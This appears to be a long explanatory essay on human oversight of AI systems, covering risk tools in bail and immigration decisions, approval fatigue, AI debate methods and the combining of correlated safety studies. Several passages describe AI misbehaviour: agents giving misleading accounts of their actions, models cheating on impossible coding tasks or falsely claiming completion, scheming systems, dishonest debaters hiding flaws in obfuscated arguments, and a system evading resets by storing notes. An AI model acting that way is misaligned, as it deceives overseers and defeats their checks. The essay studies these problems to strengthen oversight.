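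In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

According to an excerpt from *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a tool used in immigration detention stopped recommending release in June 2017, so it recommended detention much more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to overrule it, and supervisors partly offset this by reversing more of the officers' decisions to release. The records of these decisions don't show whether the officers failed to notice the change, agreed with it, or knew what their superiors wanted.

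The better and worse bail judges had similar override rates, so an override rate is a poor measure of how well people check. Records from a single workplace also can't show why people checked well. All the call workers in Allegheny County had the original files and most had experience from before the tool, so De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test what would have happened without the files or the experience.

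A randomised trial can show some of the effects of giving a judge risk scores, even though nobody can observe how the people she jails would have behaved if released. Suppose a court gives a judge scores in 1,000 cases chosen at random and withholds them in another 1,000, and she releases 800 people in each group. Of those released, 100 misbehave in the group with scores and 120 in the group without. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would misbehave if released. With the scores, she must therefore have jailed about 20 more of them and about 20 fewer harmless people.

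The trial still can't give an exact score to an algorithm that makes the decisions alone. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the difficulty with small loans, a problem he met as a student while advising a lender. Suppose loan officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants and an algorithm would have accepted 100 of the 300. If all 100 would have defaulted, the algorithm makes 100 mistakes that the officers avoided. If all 100 would have repaid, the officers made 100 mistakes that the algorithm avoids. More generally, let $p$ be the share of applicants whom the officers refuse and the algorithm would accept, and let a wrongly refused loan cost $\ell$ times as much as a default. The difference in average cost between the algorithm and the officers is then uncertain by

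$$p - (-\ell p) = (1 + \ell)\,p.$$

If all mistakes count equally and $p = 0.1$, the range is 0.2, or 200 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. Comparing the algorithm with two groups of officers who follow different policies can narrow this range, because each group's decisions reveal some outcomes that the other's do not. More data of the same kind would not narrow it.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael and colleagues developed methods for testing whether algorithms improve human decisions and applied them to their own randomised trial of a bail algorithm. The risk scores did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the scores, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate.

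This seems to contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than the algorithm, but the two studies cover different courts and tools and measure accuracy differently. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while the trial also counted people jailed unnecessarily, so a tool that recommends jailing too many people would score worse in the trial but not in the other study. A court can't assume that either result applies to its own judges. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the literature on judges, concludes that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that researchers still know little about how judges respond to it.

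### Keeping in practice and keeping up

The Allegheny County hotline workers had the advantage of learning the job without a score on the screen, which new workers won't have. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem as one of the "ironies of automation". People who oversee an automatic system need more skill than before, because they have to take over when it fails, but they get less practice.

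*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) reviews the preceding four decades of automation. It cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. Endsley concludes that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. They may also fail to realise that they have lost track. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little relation between how well people thought they understood a situation and how well they actually did. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent thought the autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, and 45 per cent said it made them more complacent.

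A list of accidents leaves out the ones that automation prevented. Pilots also have to take over within seconds or minutes, whereas a doctor can usually postpone a discharge until the afternoon. Doctors and pilots are more alike in how they lose practice. After ten years of reading the system's risk estimate first, a doctor may no longer have an independent opinion to compare it with.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, also generate plans, reasoning, tool choices and results faster than users can review them. Agents often ask for permission, and users who keep getting these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some researchers call this "approval fatigue".

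Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an hour, one of them harmful, and the person in charge has time to examine 20. If she picks them at random, she has a one in ten chance of seeing the harmful one, however good she is at judging the actions she examines.

Reviewers respond by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Relying on tests is often sensible, since a test checks what the code does and its result is quick to read, but it fails when no test covers the fault. Relying on the plan is riskier, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own actions.

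*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues for a position, and much of its evidence about agents comes from users' own accounts and early studies. These accounts are good evidence that reviewers feel overwhelmed, but they don't show how many more errors reviewers miss when the volume of work doubles. An employer could measure this by planting known errors in a sample of the agents' work and counting how many the reviewers catch on busy and quiet days.

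Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skill at the underlying work. A hospital could do some of this by hiding the system's advice for a random sample of discharges until the doctor has written down her own estimate. This would keep her in practice, and the hospital could use her estimates to test whether she has information the system lacks.

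## Debate between AI systems as an aid to a human judge

A reviewer who has time to examine only 20 of an agent's 200 actions would do much better if somebody pointed her to the harmful one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving this job to a second AI system. Two systems argue for opposing answers, each looks for mistakes in the other's case, and a person decides which has won. The paper presents debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, which would learn to be truthful if truthful debaters won. Debate works only if the person can pick the right winner in a dispute she could not have settled alone.

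Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge chooses the winner. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, the judge only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough.

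If each debater always makes its best point, even a short exchange is evidence that the arguments left out were weaker, because a debater with a better objection would have used it. On a hospital ward, for example, one system might argue for discharging a patient and another for keeping the patient in. The system arguing against discharge cites a high white-cell count, which can indicate infection. The other shows the doctor the entry recording that the patient was given a steroid, which can also raise the count. The doctor then has to read one line of the record instead of weighing forty measurements.

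Repeated splitting can reduce a large claim to one small enough for the judge to check. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to her total, so at least one of those counts is wrong. Bob picks out a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check about 20 additions and test that one number.

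Irving and colleagues used this idea to prove a general result about which questions a judge can settle. In this result, a computation is quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. A judge who can only compute quickly can, working alone, answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one system supplies evidence for its answer, the judge can also settle questions in NP, such as whether a driver can visit 50 given towns in under 1,000 miles, because a proposed route is quick to check. If two systems debate for enough rounds, the judge can settle any question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time. This class includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

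The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge decides the last small claim correctly. It depends heavily on the first assumption, because Bob has to know which half of the range contains the lie, and finding out may take as much effort as counting the primes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. For real debates, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can test. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels.

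### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters were often evasive or ambiguous, so the team changed the rules to prevent this. Under the new rules for AI debaters, for example, an opponent can question a copy of a debater saved when it made a vague statement, so the debater can't later choose whichever meaning helps its case. But the team found no solution to *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate.

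They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is publicly known to have factored. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. A standard test shows that the number isn't prime, so the answer is yes, but the test doesn't find the factors. The honest debater presents the result of the test and a proof that the test is reliable.

The dishonest debater denies that there are any factors. In a slightly tightened version of the example, she uses the fact that any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. She picks a number $X$ below the square root, then claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and that there is none between $X$ and the square root. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range, as Bob did with the primes,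 and find a factor within about 1,000 rounds, but much of the world's encryption relies on nobody being able to do that.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater, claiming that his proof must contain a mistake somewhere, though she can't say where. Any step the judge examines in the honest proof will be correct, but so will almost any step in the dishonest argument.

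Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in his proof would be fairly easy to find, while a factor of RSA-2048 would not, so failing to find a mistake is much stronger evidence for his claim than failing to find a factor is for his opponent's. They found no such reply in their physics debates, which were about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. For every physics question they studied, they thought someone could build a dishonest argument that looked just like an honest one.

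To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest person would say. It should probably be true if her answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She assumes it and repeats the process. If her answer is wrong, she ends up with several false assumptions, which are enough to support it. Neither she nor her opponent knows which ones are false, so questioning her doesn't reveal them.

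Spot checks are little help with a long argument. If one step in 200 is flawed, a judge who checks ten at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and she would have to check 100 for an even chance. She can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest arguments about the physics questions contained about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out.

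The judge also can't accept an argument just because each step looks sound. Suppose an honest argument has 100 independent steps and she is 99 per cent certain of each. The chance that all of them are true is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, so she should doubt the conclusion even though she has no serious doubt about any one step. To be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion, she would need to be about 99.9 per cent sure of each step. Barnes and Christiano thought it unreasonable to expect even 99 per cent certainty from their judges.

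### Knowledge that no short argument conveys

An honest debater may also know the right answer for reasons he can't put into steps. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge people work out by reasoning from knowledge they pick up from many examples. Debate is designed to check the first kind. A radiologist who has read 50,000 chest X-rays may be right to feel 90 per cent sure that a shadow is harmless. To prove this to a layperson, she would have to describe the shadow's shape and texture, defend each description and explain why each one matters. She might not manage it in a week, because her confidence comes from having seen what became of thousands of similar shadows.

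Barnes and Christiano believe experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in far more answers than they could justify to a layperson in writing. An AI system trained on data from millions of patients could be in the same position. If it relies on a faint pattern across many readings, it may be right and still lose the debate to a system that offers a neat explanation based on just one reading.

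In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) claim that an AI system's advantage over people probably lies more in facts it has learned than in computation. They start from the widely held thesis that a general-purpose computer, if necessary a quantum one, can efficiently imitate any physical machine. It follows that even a very advanced AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of problems that computers can't solve today. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a case, it has probably learned something about the proteins that occur in nature.

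This argument is about what is likely rather than what can be proved. It doesn't show that computation matters little, because a machine that only calculates much faster than a person can reach answers that no person could check by hand. But it plausibly describes a discharge system, whose main advantage over the doctor is data on far more patients than she will ever meet. If so, the mathematical results on debate apply to a different problem from hers. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people will have to either restrict themselves to arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from its data.

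### Estimating where the flaw might be

Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but an experienced reviewer can often say which parts are likely to contain one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) base a debate method on this difference. They first proposed the method in 2025. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

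In the RSA example, the estimator could give each of the two claims about factors a 50 per cent chance. To win, the dishonest prover would have to show that one of these figures is too low, but it can't locate the factors either. If neither system can locate the flaw, the estimator now wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this, on average over many questions, with not much more computing power than the prover.

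Some true claims lose as well, because an honest prover may also be unable to show that low probabilities are wrong. She can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The argument with 100 steps is unstable, since reducing the probability of each step from 99.9 to 99 per cent reduces that of the conclusion from 90 to 37 per cent. The same change would hardly affect an argument that needs only most of 100 separate tests to succeed. A prover who has written a program can therefore make her case stable by supplying many overlapping tests. If every available argument for a true claim is unstable, the method rejects the claim.

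An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused a mistake in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same kind of claim. Suppose everyone accepts that a claim is true if most published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice lists two-thirds of the papers as doing both. If the claim is false, no more than half of the papers do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those on her list. Each time Bob picks a paper from her list at random, he has at least a 25 per cent chance of catching her. After ten picks, his chance of having caught her is at least about 94 per cent.

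If Alice instead claims a bare majority, 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry could change the result, and checking one entry at random might catch it only 2 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he can show this.

Checking takes much less work when the argument passes this test. Suppose claims split into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, which gives nearly a million small claims at the bottom. If Bob has a 25 per cent chance of following the lie at each level, one run of the debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching it, and about 190 runs have a 95 per cent chance.

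This method suits some systems much better than others. Suppose a patient is in danger if at least six of ten variables are on, and Alice lists nine as on. If she is wrong about the danger, at most five are on, so at least four of her nine entries are false and one random check has at least a 44 per cent chance of finding one. Under the parity rule, where an odd number of variables being on means danger, a single false value reverses the answer. A random check has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it among ten variables, and 2.5 per cent among forty. Debate is therefore least efficient where the exact combination of variables matters most, which is also where a doctor most needs help.

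Li and colleagues prove that no other method that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on the same arguments. To do better, researchers would have to assume something about how people's judgements relate to one another.

### Liars on both sides and judges who slip

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object that debate assumes one of the two systems is arguing for the truth. That assumption may be false if the systems share a blind spot or both have something to hide. They suggest questioning a single system and resetting it to an earlier state after each question, so that it can't adjust its answers to one another. The method fails if the system can store notes where the reset doesn't erase them. Like the methods above, it also needs a conclusion that still holds when a small share of the answers are wrong. In a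 test with up to 67 million small judgements, the checker needed to look at about 76, but an image classifier stood in for the human.

Most of this theory assumes that the human's small judgements are correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for human error and show that each additional check protects against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose one failed check is enough to reject a claim, a check exposes a false claim 30 per cent of the time, and the person wrongly fails a sound step 2 per cent of the time.

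| Number of checks | False claims that get through | True claims that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 81.7% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 66.8% |

Real errors may be more common than this. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments but disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

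If debate is used to train AI systems, the judge's mistakes could also do lasting damage. Lechner and colleagues construct worst cases in which a few wrong verdicts make a system learn many wrong answers. Nobody knows how closely real training resembles these cases.

### Trials with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time.

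Early trials of debate used reading-comprehension questions. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), debate often helped judges no more than simple baselines did. The paper proposes instead that the systems cooperate to reduce a disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify.

Later researchers let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, however, Khan's group found that judges agreed more with a stronger adviser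 and so became less accurate. In the human consultancies run by Michael's group, many mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Three newer studies used questions about which people already have beliefs or lack expertise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics, and the AI debaters could cite reference sources. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people were given questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They talked to a language model that had answered three-quarters of the questions correctly, and half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological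 developments, and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the subject.

| Study | Help the judges had | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser, wrong about half the time | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Conversation with the model | 55% (both groups) | 69% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Arguments for both answers, then conversation | 55% (both groups) | 73% |
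| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser, wrong half the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate did better than consultancy, which uses a single adviser, by about ten percentage points. The gap was 15 points among judges with mainstream views and under 5 among sceptics. The sceptics' gap could easily be chance, though their accuracy with debate rose by 7 points, the same as for mainstream judges. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of consultancy sessions, compared with 9 per cent of debate sessions.

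This comparison depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. From the detailed results of Rahman and colleagues, one can work out that judges ended up right 84 per cent of the time when the adviser was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to an adviser that was right with probability $p$, their accuracy would be

$$0.84\,p + 0.37\,(1-p).$$

This exceeds debate's 70.1 per cent once $p$ is above about 0.70. A hospital with a system that is right nine times in ten would therefore make better decisions by using the system's plain advice than by using a debate as good as this one. Debate is more attractive when the hospital doesn't know how reliable the system is, or fears it may be deliberately arguing for the wrong side.

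Recchia and colleagues used the more realistic kind of adviser, one that is usually right. Overall, people who talked to the model got 71 per cent right, significantly worse than the model's 75 per cent. Arguments for both answers made no significant difference to overall accuracy. They helped on the questions the model had got wrong, but this result came from an exploratory analysis. When people caught the model's errors, they often did so by drawing out contradictions, which won't work on a system whose mistakes are consistent.

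In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes per question looking for evidence online. They had already seen the model's answer, which was again right 75 per cent of the time. Half also had a list of research questions that the model had suggested for checking its claims. That group got 73 per cent right and the other 74 per cent. Despite up to 16 hours of research per person, neither group did better than if it had accepted every answer. People became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute such errors partly to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

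An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, as people who talked to a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse if they talked to the model for more than one turn. People may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. This is a sensible way to use knowledge the model lacks, but it becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

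The gain from debate in the study by Carro and colleagues is statistically significant, but the debate group's initial accuracy was low. Its members were right only 41.3 per cent of the time beforehand, worse than guessing, while the consultancy group started at 51.3 per cent. The percentages imply about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, and with groups this small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

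Accuracy rose more when the researchers combined the judges' answers in small groups, using a vote that gave confident people more weight. It went from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. In the debate and deliberation experiments, people were right 61.3 per cent of the time overall, but 75 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A hospital could use confidence ratings to decide which verdicts to send for another opinion.

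Since human time is expensive, developers would like language models to judge most debates. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and apparently lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

These trials also do not show what will happen as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the stronger system improved.

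### Questions with known answers and systems with hidden factors

In all these trials, somebody already knew the answer, which was in a text, a scientific article or the notes of the expert who wrote the question. A debater who was right could usually point to supporting evidence, and the researchers could score the verdict at once. No judge had to predict an outcome that was still unknown, such as what would happen to a patient over the next thirty days.

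How well the results carry over depends on who knows about the hidden factor. The trials with a hidden text closely resemble the case where the steroid is in the system's data but the doctor hasn't seen it. Debate should help there, because one of the systems has a reason to mention the steroid and she can verify it by opening the page. If only the doctor knows that the patient lives alone, neither system can mention it. A debater might still say that the discharge is safe "provided somebody is with him at night", which would remind her that nobody will be. The trials didn't test this, since they gave judges no private information about the cases.

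Debate can't reveal a factor that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The same applies when a pharmacy is about to dispense the wrong tablets and nobody knows it. One debater can correctly warn that such errors happen, and the other can correctly answer that they are rare. This may help the doctor understand the general risk, but not whether this patient will get the wrong tablets.

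Chance causes a further difficulty. Irving and colleagues show that debaters could settle a dispute about a long simulation by halving it repeatedly until they disagree about a single step, but only if each step has a fixed result. The steps in a patient's recovery don't, so the debaters would have to argue about probabilities, which are hard to judge fairly. If one debater gives a probability of 99.99 per cent and the true probability is 98 per cent, the overconfident debater will look better 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore score probabilities by a rule that penalises confident mistakes so heavily that the other two cases outweigh the 98. A discharge has no outcome to score until the thirty days are over.

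The judges' probabilities were not very good even on settled questions. Rahman and colleagues measured them with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after a debate. A doctor who has to tell a 4 per cent risk from a 12 per cent one needs much finer judgement.

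Researchers could test debate on such questions using old records of hospital discharges whose outcomes are known. They could remove one important fact from the debaters' data in some cases, and ask doctors to estimate the probability of the outcome before and after the debate. It would be more useful to compare the doctors' final estimates with the system's own, since a debate may improve a doctor's forecast and still leave it less accurate than the advice she is checking.

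## Combining many pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions

A hospital can test a method of checking on old discharge records, because they include the outcomes. A company deciding whether to release a new AI system has no comparable records, because the outcome comes only after the release. It has to combine many indirect studies into one judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this judgement can be badly wrong even if every study is sound.

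Bowkis and colleagues discuss a plan in which AI agents gradually take over research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Each generation of agents would study the next and help people estimate the probability that it is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer would put the new generation to work, partly on assessing its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves, so they consider only honest mistakes.

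### Research judgements without a clear test

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, are *crisp*, meaning they have a clear test of success. *Fuzzy* tasks have no such test, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People can still easily supervise many fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether a picture shows a bus, even though hardly anyone could specify the criteria. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

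One of these tasks is deciding what an experiment implies about a powerful AI system. A developer can't safely put the system in a position to do serious harm to see what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as its answers to honesty tests or the behaviour of a weaker model. Somebody then has to judge how much the substitute reveals about what the system would do in that position.

Scientists have made lasting mistakes in judgements of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Physicists gave up this idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They corrected the mistake because they kept testing their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on such later correction, since one overconfident assessment could lead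 to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic about evaluating experimental alignment research than Carlsmith, who is fairly hopeful about it in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* They argue even experiments that look clear-cut involve many judgement calls. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to test for them and how to interpret what the model did. Reviewers might evaluate such an experiment correctly and still misjudge what it implies about a more capable system.

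### Why errors by AI researchers may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers may find AI agents' mistakes harder to catch than human researchers' mistakes. One is that developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Suppose a batch of papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch all the obvious errors and a tenth of the subtle ones. They catch 82 and miss 18. If training then removes the obvious errors, reviewers catch 2 of the remaining 20 and still miss 18, so the share they catch falls from 82 per cent to 10 per cent. A reviewer who finds two errors and assumes the old rate still holds will think hardly any are left. The number of missed errors rises only if training also replaces obvious errors with subtle ones, which Bowkis and colleagues think could happen.

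Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a filename that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who noticed the name could fix it in seconds, but models can also detect much fainter clues, in places where a human reviewer would not look.

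Agents produce research faster than people can read it, and they may come to rely on concepts or patterns that people can't follow. Copies of the same model also share training data and other influences, so they are more likely than a group of human researchers to make the same mistake.

The evidence for this is still indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29 per cent of attempts. These figures show that agents sometimes present bad work as good, but they only cover cases that people caught. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, so their claim is mainly a forecast about more capable agents doing harder work.

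### Ten favourable studies

Even if reviewers caught every error in every paper, they could still make mistakes when combining the papers. Pieces of evidence are *correlated* if they can all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading.

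Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose each study comes out in favour of "safe" with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it is not. All ten come out in favour. Before the studies, the reviewer thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If she treats the studies as independent, then

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{ten favourable}) = \frac{0.4^{10}}{0.8^{10} + 0.4^{10}} = \frac{1}{1{,}025} \approx 0.1\%.$$

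Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case every study would favour "safe" regardless. The probability of ten favourable studies is $0.9 \times 0.8^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.197$ if the system is safe and $0.9 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.100$ if it is unsafe, so

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{ten favourable}) \approx \frac{0.100}{0.197 + 0.100} \approx 34\%.$$

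The risk that the system is unsafe is about 34 per cent, more than 300 times what the reviewer thought, though she may have read each study correctly. Ten favourable results out of ten are certain if the shared assumption is false, but have only about an 11 per cent chance ($0.8^{10}$) if it is true and the system is safe. Getting all ten therefore raises the probability that the assumption is false from 10 per cent to 67 per cent. If it is false, the studies provide no evidence about safety and the chance that the system is unsafe is still 50 per cent, so the overall risk is about half of 67 per cent.

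Beyond a certain point, more agreement makes things worse.

| Studies, all favourable | Chance of "unsafe" if independent | With a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 36% |
| 2 | 20% | 27% |
| 4 | 6% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 34% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 48% |

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the tests cryptographers use to decide whether a number is prime. They found that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to reach. Some analyses of the prime-number tests had underestimated the rate of one kind of error by a factor of up to $2^{80}$, about a million billion billion.

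An unfavourable study can even be reassuring. In this example, a false shared assumption makes every study favourable, so if nine of the ten studies favour "safe" and one does not, the assumption must be true and the chance that the system is unsafe is only 0.6 per cent. The example is extreme, however. If a false assumption still let one study in twenty come out unfavourable, the chance would be 28 per cent if all ten studies were favourable and 11 per cent if nine of the ten were.

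Better studies of the same kind would help, but even if they were perfect whenever the assumption held, the chance that the system is unsafe would still be $0.1/1.1$, or about 9 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the analysis rests on a mistake, as with the earlier correction for a flawed risk analysis. An eleventh favourable study that makes the same assumption would raise the 34 per cent to 36. An equally informative one that doesn't depend on the assumption would lower it to 20.

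### Objections

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that people would not be so gullible. They would know that some AI-produced research is bad without knowing which, so they would give all of it less weight and stay closer to what they already believed. The main harm would then be wasted effort, because millions of AI-written papers would count for no more than thousands of human ones.

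This is plausible, but how people apply the discount matters. Suppose the reviewer treats each favourable study as making "safe" 1.2 times as likely relative to "unsafe", rather than twice as likely, as it would at face value. She puts the chance of "unsafe" at a cautious 14 per cent after ten studies, but at about one in 80 million after a hundred. If the studies share an assumption, she needs a limit on how far all of them together can move her. Even refusing to go below 10 per cent on evidence of one kind would work better than carefully discounting every paper.

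Another reader thought the argument addressed too modest a plan. Many people hope that AI systems will build a whole theory of alignment from the ground up, as well as test their successors. Such a theory might replace many loosely related experiments with a single argument, which would leave less evidence to combine. But someone would still have to judge whether the theory is right and applies to a real system, and it might be the kind of argument that people can't follow.

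A reader who works on testing physical AI systems argued that part of the problem is easier to supervise than it seems. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them the tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds that the list leaves out. This replaces one vague judgement about safety with many results that people can check. The reader accepted that this approach doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence and that nobody can prove the list complete.

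### Why splitting the question is not enough

Many proposals for *scalable oversight*, methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks they can't judge unaided, also split a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, a judge may have to check only one small step of a long argument. Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties in applying this approach to a safety assessment.

Some of the smaller questions are still vague. For example, one might ask how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next system is scheming, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. Splitting the assessment is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

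The other difficulty remains even if people judge every part perfectly. Suppose ten checkers each take one of the ten studies. Each correctly allows for the 10 per cent chance that the assumption is false, and concludes that a favourable result is $0.82/0.46 \approx 1.78$ times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If somebody multiplies the ten answers, they get "safe" as about 324 times as likely as "unsafe", which leaves a 0.3 per cent chance that the system is unsafe. The right answer is still 34 per cent, because the studies share a single 10 per cent risk, and multiplying treats it as ten separate risks that are very unlikely to come true together.

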